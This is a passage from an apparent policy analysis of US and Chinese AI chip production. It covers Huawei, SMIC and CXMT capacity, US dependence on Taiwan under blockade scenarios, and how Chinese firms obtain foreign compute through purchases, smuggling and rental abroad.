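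Estimates of how many AI chips China can make vary a lot, but its gap with the US is so large that the variation makes little difference. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire assumed that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026 in his median case and two million in his high case. The high case gives the percentages that Anthropic uses, and the median case gives less than 3% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 1% in 2027. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 50 to one between the two countries. Epoch AI's ratio is 25 to one for all Ascend chips and nearly 200 to one for those with Chinese-made HBM.

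### Memory

Huawei has so far relied mostly on South Korean HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 2025) counted 13 million stacks that China had obtained. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including seven million in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks in 2026.

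After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on Chinese memory makers, above all CXMT. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with about 10% of global revenue. HBM is harder to make because the manufacturer has to thin the DRAM chips, stack them and connect them through tiny vertical channels. In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* put CXMT's yield, the share of output that works, at 20 to 30% for HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM. SK Hynix achieves about 70%. To get the same number of working chips, CXMT would need to start with two to four times as many as SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

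No Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei has its own HBM design but does not disclose who manufactures it. If Tom's Hardware is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. CXMT could begin mass production of HBM3E in 2027, and Alibaba and the chip designer Cambricon are already testing samples, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

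Epoch AI's forecast assumes that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These figures come from SemiAnalysis, so the two organisations' forecasts are not independent. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, which makes a large difference when production is growing this quickly.

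In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make one million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's later estimate. Huawei can still make many more chips because half of them use no HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C, but its memory delivers data at half the speed.

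Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the first stage of answering a request, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. The chip does a lot of calculation in this stage for each byte it reads from memory. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer piece by piece and has to keep rereading its weights, so slow memory delays it much more. Huawei therefore reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode and training. The cheaper 950PR eases the HBM shortage, but a company that serves a model to users still needs enough 950DTs or other HBM chips for decode.

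### SMIC's factories

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces processors at 7 nanometres, a generation that Nvidia last used in 2020. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, it has to print fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones, which use longer-wavelength light. It does this by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and creates another chance of a defect.

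SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip packs 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to stay about twice as dense through 2030. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports, from a teardown of a Huawei phone chip, that N+3 matches the density of N6, an older TSMC process. That is a considerable achievement without EUV, but AI chips are larger than phone chips and therefore harder to make.

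Size matters because defects are scattered across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one that ruins it. In Epoch AI's example, the density of defects that gives a 137-square-millimetre phone chip a yield of 70% would give an 800-square-millimetre AI chip a yield of only 12%. Huawei has responded by making its AI chips from smaller pieces. The 910C joins two pieces of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 joins two of about 400. At the same density of defects, the yield of each piece would be about 18% for the 910C and 35% for the 950.

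SMIC's yields are secret. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports of yields below 50% at 7 nanometres, against 90% at TSMC. TechInsights, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), doubts that N+3 is suitable for data-centre chips because it expects the yields to be too low. Epoch AI is more optimistic and assumes that Huawei uses N+3 for both the 950 and its successor.

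Analysts disagree about whether SMIC has enough capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. This is the highest serious forecast for Chinese production, but five million 910Cs would equal about 3.8 million H100s, or a sixth of what Nvidia will ship this year.

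Liang and Li of the trade publication Digitimes consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). SMIC was using 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and added capacity for only 8,000 large wafers a month, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026). But these figures cover all its factories, and the growth in orders came mainly from chips other than processors, so they are weak evidence about the advanced lines. If wafers run short before memory, Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei are too high.

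Huawei's Chinese competitors are growing quickly. Cambricon's revenue doubled in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reported that Alibaba's chief executive called its Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. But a good new design adds little to national production when its owner must compete with Huawei for the same wafers and memory. Epoch AI expects this competition to reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

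China has also begun to make its own DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses to make chips. A state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five advanced ones in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. For now they are mainly insurance in case Western governments block more sales of foreign machines or stop ASML from servicing those China already has.

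### Bigger chips, linked systems and software

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each generation, which would make the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, four times as powerful as the 950. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging. But a larger package contains more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory. Nvidia is also making its packages larger, and it fills them with denser silicon.

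Huawei brought some of these plans forward in September 2026. The Ascend 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Tom's Hardware). Epoch AI had calculated that Nvidia's best chip in 2027, Rubin, would be 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's best, which it took to be the Ascend 950. Rubin would be about nine times as powerful as the 960DT. Somala and Bye (2026) take the new schedule into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, in both chip performance and total output.

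Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 and its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD is supposed to connect 8,192. On paper, a full SuperPoD would have the processing power of about 17 racks of Nvidia's B300. In practice it may deliver less, because distant chips have to send data through shared links that can become congested, while every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed.

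The SuperPoD works best for models that Huawei's engineers can divide so that most traffic stays between neighbouring chips. Mixture-of-experts models may be suitable because engineers can spread the experts (the parts of the model that switch on and off) over many chips, which exchange very short messages. Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works. Huawei says it has more than 1,000 linked systems in use (Global Times, *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*, 2026), but the SuperPoD it showed in July had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum.

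Linking chips also doesn't increase their number. McGuire calculated that even in his high case, Huawei could build only about 600 full SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

Software further reduces the computing power Huawei's chips deliver in practice. On paper the 910C has 76% of an H100's processing power, but DeepSeek's engineers measured about 60%. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the training, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

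This weakness may be the easiest to fix. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding problems in it, and Chinese laboratories are starting to do the same for Huawei. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports, citing people who spoke to its reporters, that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips. If that succeeds, it would show that a Chinese laboratory can train a leading model mainly on Chinese chips. The chips would still be scarce, and Huawei admits that it cannot meet Chinese demand.

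### What changes by 2028

To see what holds Huawei back, Epoch AI calculated how much Huawei could produce with only Chinese HBM, excluding smuggled memory, the old stockpile and chips such as the 950PR. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would have, and 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total processing power.

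By 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei, because CXMT would be making far more HBM with better yields. But Nvidia's chips would have improved faster, giving them nine times as much processing power per gigabyte, so its advantage in total processing power would still be about 100 times. Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it makes from all sources in 2026, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

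More memory alone would therefore not be enough. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei could instead put more processing power with each gigabyte of memory, but it would need more wafers from SMIC, which could become the bottleneck.

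Epoch AI also made a rough estimate for 2030 using generous assumptions about Chinese memory. It assumed that by the end of that year, Chinese factories would start two million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but it is half to three quarters of what Nvidia makes in 2026, enough for a country to do a great deal even if its rival had many more.

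The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage by this measure would be 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028. Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than processing power, so a chip three or four years behind trails by less in bandwidth. The Ascend 950DT has half the processing power of an H100 but roughly the same bandwidth. At an assumed price of $20,000, it offers as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at $40,000.

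The better measure depends on the task. Processing power matters most for training and prefill, while bandwidth often limits decode. Huawei is therefore more competitive in serving finished models than the figures in H100-equivalents suggest, though a gap of 32 times is still very large.

### What electricity can make up for

China's ample electricity helps offset one weakness of its chips, their energy inefficiency. In Blablová and Rahman's comparison, Huawei's 910C performs about half as many calculations per unit of energy as Nvidia's B200. Cheap power also makes it easier to run Huawei's large linked systems, whose many optical connections use extra electricity.

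Additional power plants would hardly increase China's computing power this decade, because the country will have too few chips to use the extra electricity. If all 1.5 million of Huawei's chips for 2026 used as much power as a 910C, about 700 watts each, they would need roughly one gigawatt before cooling. Even 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 would need only about 17 gigawatts at the 910C's efficiency, a small part of the 280 gigawatts of spare power that Rhodium Group expects China to have.

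Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. It has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited by Hindustan Times.

### The dates that matter

Some observers expect a turning point much sooner than 2030. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, says Chinese chipmakers could begin to catch up with demand in 2027, after four years of work on replacements for foreign tools. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The UBS forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's, because if foreign chips disappear from the Chinese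 market, the domestic share will rise even if the total supply stays small.

Huawei plans to catch up by stacking two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area without printing them smaller, and it shortens some of the connections between them. Huawei reports that its first phone chip with the technique has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, although it folded only the most critical parts. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. In 2031, Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, the generation TSMC plans for 2029.

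The technique suits China because Chinese companies can still import most of the machines that bond the layers. But an AI chip is much larger and hotter than a phone chip, and both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, only about 1% of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre pieces would be usable. Huawei also calculates transistor density by dividing the number of transistors in all layers by the area of one layer. If AMD did the same, its MI450X would already exceed Huawei's target for 2031, according to figures from SemiAnalysis in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Nvidia is expected to stack much denser layers from 2028.

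If China could build its own EUV machines, it would remove the deeper limit on SMIC. Engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, partly by taking apart old ASML machines. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the prototype produces the right kind of light but had not made a working chip at the time of writing. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The prototype's mirrors are still less accurate than those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

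The light source is another difficulty. A Chinese startup showed a 15-watt one in 2026 and needs another three to five years to turn it into a product, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML found even 125 to 150 watts far too little for mass production. After a first working chip in 2028 or 2030, SMIC would therefore need several more years before it could make millions of them, so Chinese EUV would matter mainly in a race that continued well into the 2030s.

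## How far the US lead depends on Taiwan

The American lead in AI hardware relies on chips that American companies design and Taiwanese factories make, using Dutch lithography machines and mostly Korean memory. The 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship in 2026 depend on Taiwan's factories being able to operate and export. If a blockade or war stopped production or exports, the United States would keep the chips it already has but receive very few new ones, while China continued making its own.

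### Where the parts come from

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including processors for phones and computers, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS. TSMC also had a record 72.5% of the overall contract chipmaking market, which includes older technology, in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. Goujon and colleagues calculate that TSMC's capacity at nodes below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times what Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometres.

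Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, is even more concentrated. All of TSMC's capacity for the method it uses on Nvidia's chips is in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and of HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. AI companies could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but other buyers used too little packaging for outbidding them to add much.

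SK Hynix and Samsung supply about 85% of HBM, and Micron supplies the other 15%, according to Goujon and colleagues. Micron is American, but it makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. No factory in the United States makes or packages HBM.

### What Arizona can make

TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* reports that Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the state in 2026, and that AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. The factory also makes processors for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but TSMC then sends all of them about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging.

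TSMC's second Arizona factory, which will make 3-nanometre chips, should begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that machines will start to arrive at the third factory in September 2027. TSMC aims to start volume production there by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth factory on December 4.

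The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) now puts TSMC's whole US plan at $265 billion and 12 factories and packaging plants. But in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said there was no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion. TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan, so the American share of its production will rise more slowly than one might expect from the size of the US investment.

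Packaging will take longer to move to the US than processor production. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production in Arizona in early 2028 but does not expect to finish the larger second part of its site until the end of 2029. TSMC expects to have its own packaging in Arizona before 2029, and SK Hynix aims to mass-produce packaged HBM in Indiana in the second half of 2028. Tom's Hardware concludes that the first AI chips to go through processor manufacturing, memory packaging and final packaging entirely in the US will arrive around 2028 to 2029.

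The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term in January 2029, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible". The American goal could be met without moving that much, because Taiwan's capacity also supplies the rest of the world.

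An American share of 40% is conceivable if only processors are counted. A Blackwell chip contains two processors of about 800 square millimetres each, and a standard wafer holds about 60 of them. If two thirds of them work, each wafer is enough for 20 chips, and the 5.9 million chips Nvidia will ship in 2026 would need about 25,000 wafers a month. Intel's newest factory in Arizona can process more than 10,000 wafers a week, or over 40,000 a month. But the American share of finished Nvidia chips is zero today and will stay zero until the packaging plants open.

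Intel already runs large-scale advanced packaging in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million AI chips in 2028, about as many as analysts expect Google to produce in 2026. Samsung and Intel also released 2-nanometre-generation chips before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Nvidia could not simply send its designs to either company, because Wei estimates that it takes about five years to learn another manufacturer's technology, test designs on it and build up production.

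### What a blockade would stop

China could pressure Taiwan without immediately stopping chip exports. In a scenario by the author Freymann, which the newsletter Doomberg discusses, Beijing takes control of access to the island in small steps, none serious enough to justify a war. Chips keep flowing to the United States at first, and Washington has to decide whether to risk escalation. China could cut off the supply later, or threaten to.

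A full blockade or a war would halt new supply, including most of the chips in Arizona that still need packaging. But American data centres could keep running the chips they already have for years, and operators could move them from serving customers to training new models.

How long this stock would keep the United States ahead depends on its size and on Chinese production. Suppose supply from Taiwan stops at the end of 2026 and nobody else replaces it for the time being. Nvidia's output gives a rough figure for the American stock. Nvidia ships 23 million H100-equivalents this year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of advanced AI computing at about three quarters, which would be 17 million of those. CNAS estimates that production of AI computing power has been more than tripling each year. If it has tripled, the chips from all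 earlier years add half as much again, for a total of 26 million. Chips designed by Google, Amazon and others might add six million, bringing the total to 32 million. At the current ratio of 16 to one, China would have two million.

China would get no more foreign chips or memory, so its stock would grow only through domestic production. Two paths based on Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei cover a wide range:

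- On the low path, Huawei makes one million H100-equivalents a year in 2027 and 2028, the amount Epoch AI expects in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone. Its output then doubles every year.
- On the optimistic path, Huawei's output grows by the same factor each year, about 2.1, from 880,000 in 2026 to 18 million in 2030. That is the top of Epoch AI's generous estimate for 2030.

Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, so both paths add a quarter to Huawei's output to include its competitors. The table assumes that neither country loses any chips and that the American stock stays at 32 million.

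| End of year | Chinese stock, low path (million H100-equivalents) | US-to-China ratio | Chinese stock, optimistic path (million H100-equivalents) | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.0 | 16 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 2027 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| 2028 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| 2029 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 19.9 | 1.6 |
| 2030 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 42.4 | 0.75 |
| 2031 | 22.0 | 1.5 | | |

China would catch up in mid-2030 on the optimistic path and in mid-2032 on the low one. If the American stock were a third larger or smaller, these dates would move by only about six months, because Chinese output would then be doubling every year.

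Goujon and colleagues estimate that Chinese factories could make enough processors for 1.2 million to just over six million Ascend chips in 2027, depending on yields and on how much capacity goes to AI. An Ascend 950 equals half an H100, so this is 0.6 to three million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output of 1.9 million on the optimistic path is within that range, but making that many would take far more memory than Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to supply by then. If output stayed at the low path's level until 2028 and only then rose to 18 million, China would catch up at the end of 2030.

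Some chips would fail, and if both countries lost 10% of their stock each year, China would catch up in early 2030 or at the end of 2031, a few months sooner than in the table. The loss rate may well be lower, since about two thirds of the American stock would be less than a year old when supply stopped. Companies also keep old hardware longer when they can't replace it. CNAS notes that renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, and that Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centres because it can't get enough new servers.

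Losing foreign tools would make a much bigger difference. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment, and SMIC and CXMT depend heavily on machines that foreign engineers maintain. Goujon and colleagues warn that without spare parts and servicing, these machines would degrade and eventually fail. Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would push allies to withhold parts and servicing. In a war over Taiwan, the United States and its allies would probably do so immediately. Even if this only kept Chinese production at its 2026 level of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, rather than reducing it, China would need 27 years to catch up.

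Some American production would also resume. If factories outside Taiwan supplied ten million H100-equivalents a year from 2029, a tenth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, the United States would stay ahead until early 2031 even on the optimistic path. That supply would require the new American packaging plants to open on time, although they too depend on Taiwanese engineers and research.

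It may also make more sense to compare China's total computing power with one American company's than with the whole country's. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, or a third of the American total. In the example, that is about 11 million H100-equivalents. If China pooled all its chips, it could match Google in early 2029 on the optimistic path and in late 2030 on the low one. If the American government pooled chips too, the dates in the table would apply again.

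An interruption at the end of 2026 would therefore leave the United States with more computing power than China through 2027 and 2028, the years the AI Futures Project considers decisive. But American companies would have to do without nearly all of Nvidia's expected 2028 production, which alone is about three times the whole American stock.

### Leverage and exposure

The same concentration makes American export controls possible. Because so few companies can make leading chips, Washington needs only a few governments to cooperate to keep those chips from China. Scarce manufacturing capacity adds to this leverage. CNAS points out that each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies, because even older models use the same capacity. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia shifted some of its TSMC capacity to its newer Rubin chips, which American companies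 had already ordered.

But the controls also give China less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop. People in Taiwan used to speak of a "silicon shield", the hope that China would not attack an island whose chips it needed. *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that this protection weakens as Washington cuts China off from the best chips. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an unbeatable advantage in AI, they could see an attack as a way to prevent it. *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom* (Thornhill, 2026) likewise suggests that the controls may have made disrupting American supplies less damaging to Beijing.

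On this argument, reshoring could make the next few years more dangerous, because the factories in Arizona will gradually reduce what China could gain by cutting off Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Xi Jinping has told the Chinese military to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan, and both the United States and Taiwan hold presidential elections in 2028.

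Powers-Riggs and Bresnick accept that politics will matter more than chips in any decision about Taiwan. China's economy is fragile, its military has little combat experience, and its leaders may not believe that AGI is close. US intelligence agencies judge that Beijing does not currently plan to invade in 2027. Thornhill reports that in April 2026, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 20%.

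An attack on Taiwan looks like a poor way to win the AI race. Even on the optimistic path, China would take three and a half years to catch up, and it could follow that path only if its factories kept running without the foreign parts and servicing that a war would probably cut off. The case for attacking also weakens as the United States installs more chips in its data centres. If three quarters of Nvidia's expected output for 2028 went to the United States, that year alone would add 75 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the entire stock at the end of 2026.

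## How Chinese companies obtain foreign computing power

China depends heavily on foreign chips, and a war over Taiwan would cut off its supply. In autumn 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that American-designed chips would supply about 65% of the computing power available to China in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in data centres abroad.

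### What to count

The size of the American lead in AI chips depends on which chips one counts. The researchers Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan estimated in December 2026 that the US leads China by about 11 to 1 in chips located in each country, 8 to 1 in chips each country's companies can use, and 10 to 1 in chips available to each side's top five developers.

Rental explains most of the difference between counting chips by location and counting them by user. Chips that a Malaysian data centre rents to ByteDance are not in China's total by location, but they are in the total that Chinese companies can use. If the American total were the same by either measure, Chinese companies would rent three chips abroad for every eight at home, or 27% of everything they use. Other estimates are a little lower: the Institute for Progress puts rental at nearly a quarter of Chinese supply, Hindustan Times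 reports, and *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts it at roughly a fifth.

The totals are much less certain than the shares. The Institute for Progress counts 4.6 million H100-equivalents, one million of them rented. The newsletter ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents, which would imply a total of around six million. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had put the total at only 2.8 million by adding up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented.

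A second ChinaTalk writer, working separately, estimated China's total from the computing power its AI services and training need, and also reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need at least 431,000 by this estimate, and training needs another 128,000. The writer multiplied the sum by five, assuming that only 20% of China's chips are running at any moment. The writer considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million, so the agreement between the two methods may be partly luck.

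The United States probably has about 32 million H100-equivalents, judging mainly by Nvidia's sales. Dividing that by 4.6 million gives a ratio of 7 to 1, close to Pilz and Khan's ratio by user. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) gives 6 or 7 to 1 for 2027 if controls stay loose. The 80,000 Hours ratio of 16 to 1 therefore probably understates what Chinese companies can use. ServerNews describes it as a ratio for training compute, which may explain part of the difference.

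A larger Chinese stock of chips would barely shorten the time the United States could stay ahead without Taiwan's factories. Excluding rented chips, the Institute for Progress puts China's total at 3.6 million, which is 1.6 million more than a ratio of 16 to one implies. China's factories would be making about 20 million chips a year by the time it caught up, so the extra 1.6 million would let it catch up only about a month sooner.

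### Legal sales and stockpiles

For several years Nvidia sold China weaker chips designed to stay within US export limits. The last of these was the H20, which is better suited to running models than to training them. In 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. An H20 has only about a seventh of an H100's processing power, so the whole order equalled fewer than 200,000 H100s. The US government then tightened its controls on the H20, and Nvidia paused official exports. As a result, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

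The H200 is a far better chip. It has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, and exceeds the American control threshold almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began judging applications to sell such chips to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers have to show that American buyers will not face shortages, and the chips have to pass independent testing in the United States.

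TIME cites a report that this policy could give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s. That is about as much processing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. But the Chinese government has effectively blocked the imports. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and Hindustan Times suggests that Beijing could let them in gradually to ease the shortage.

Chinese companies also have chips they bought earlier. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress attributes nearly a quarter of Chinese supply to rental and a fifth to smuggling. That leaves somewhat more than half, or about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, for legal imports from all years and Chinese production combined.

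### Smuggling and the chips TSMC made for Huawei

Smugglers may have brought China about 900,000 H100-equivalents (a fifth of 4.6 million), roughly as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year. The number is hard to check because smugglers use ordinary trading companies and data centres as cover.

The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. If it had spent all of that on B300s at about $40,000 each, it would have the equivalent of about 640,000 H100s. Older chips or complete servers would give it less computing power for the same money. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation.

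The Commerce Department reportedly paused its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. On November 23 the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. A week later Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are.

Huawei also got around the controls by having TSMC unknowingly make its processors. The United States had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei in 2020, but other Chinese designers could still place orders. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying one of them, Sophgo, after a part matching Sophgo's order turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Public estimates of the number of such parts Huawei obtained start at about two million. An Ascend 910C uses two, so that would be enough for a million chips, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Much of what counts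 as Chinese chip production in 2024 and 2025 therefore came from Taiwan. The AI Futures Project included these chips in its estimate of Chinese computing power and expected the supply to shrink as enforcement improved.

### Renting abroad

Chinese laboratories rented newer chips than they could buy. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Financial Times reporting cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

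Rented chips also tend to be in large clusters, which developers need for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that rental supplies a third of the Chinese computing power suitable for such training, compared with a fifth of all Chinese computing power. Most rented capacity is in the Malaysian state of Johor, where three sites account for about 94% of the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Together, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, close to Huawei's output over the same period.

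Chinese companies wanted much more foreign computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's rented capacity. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

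### The November 2026 rule

For years it was unclear whether American law allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. In October 2023 BIS banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not say whether renting out the chips counted. It had earlier advised that it did not regulate the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. In May 2025 BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the end of the Biden administration, without replacing it.

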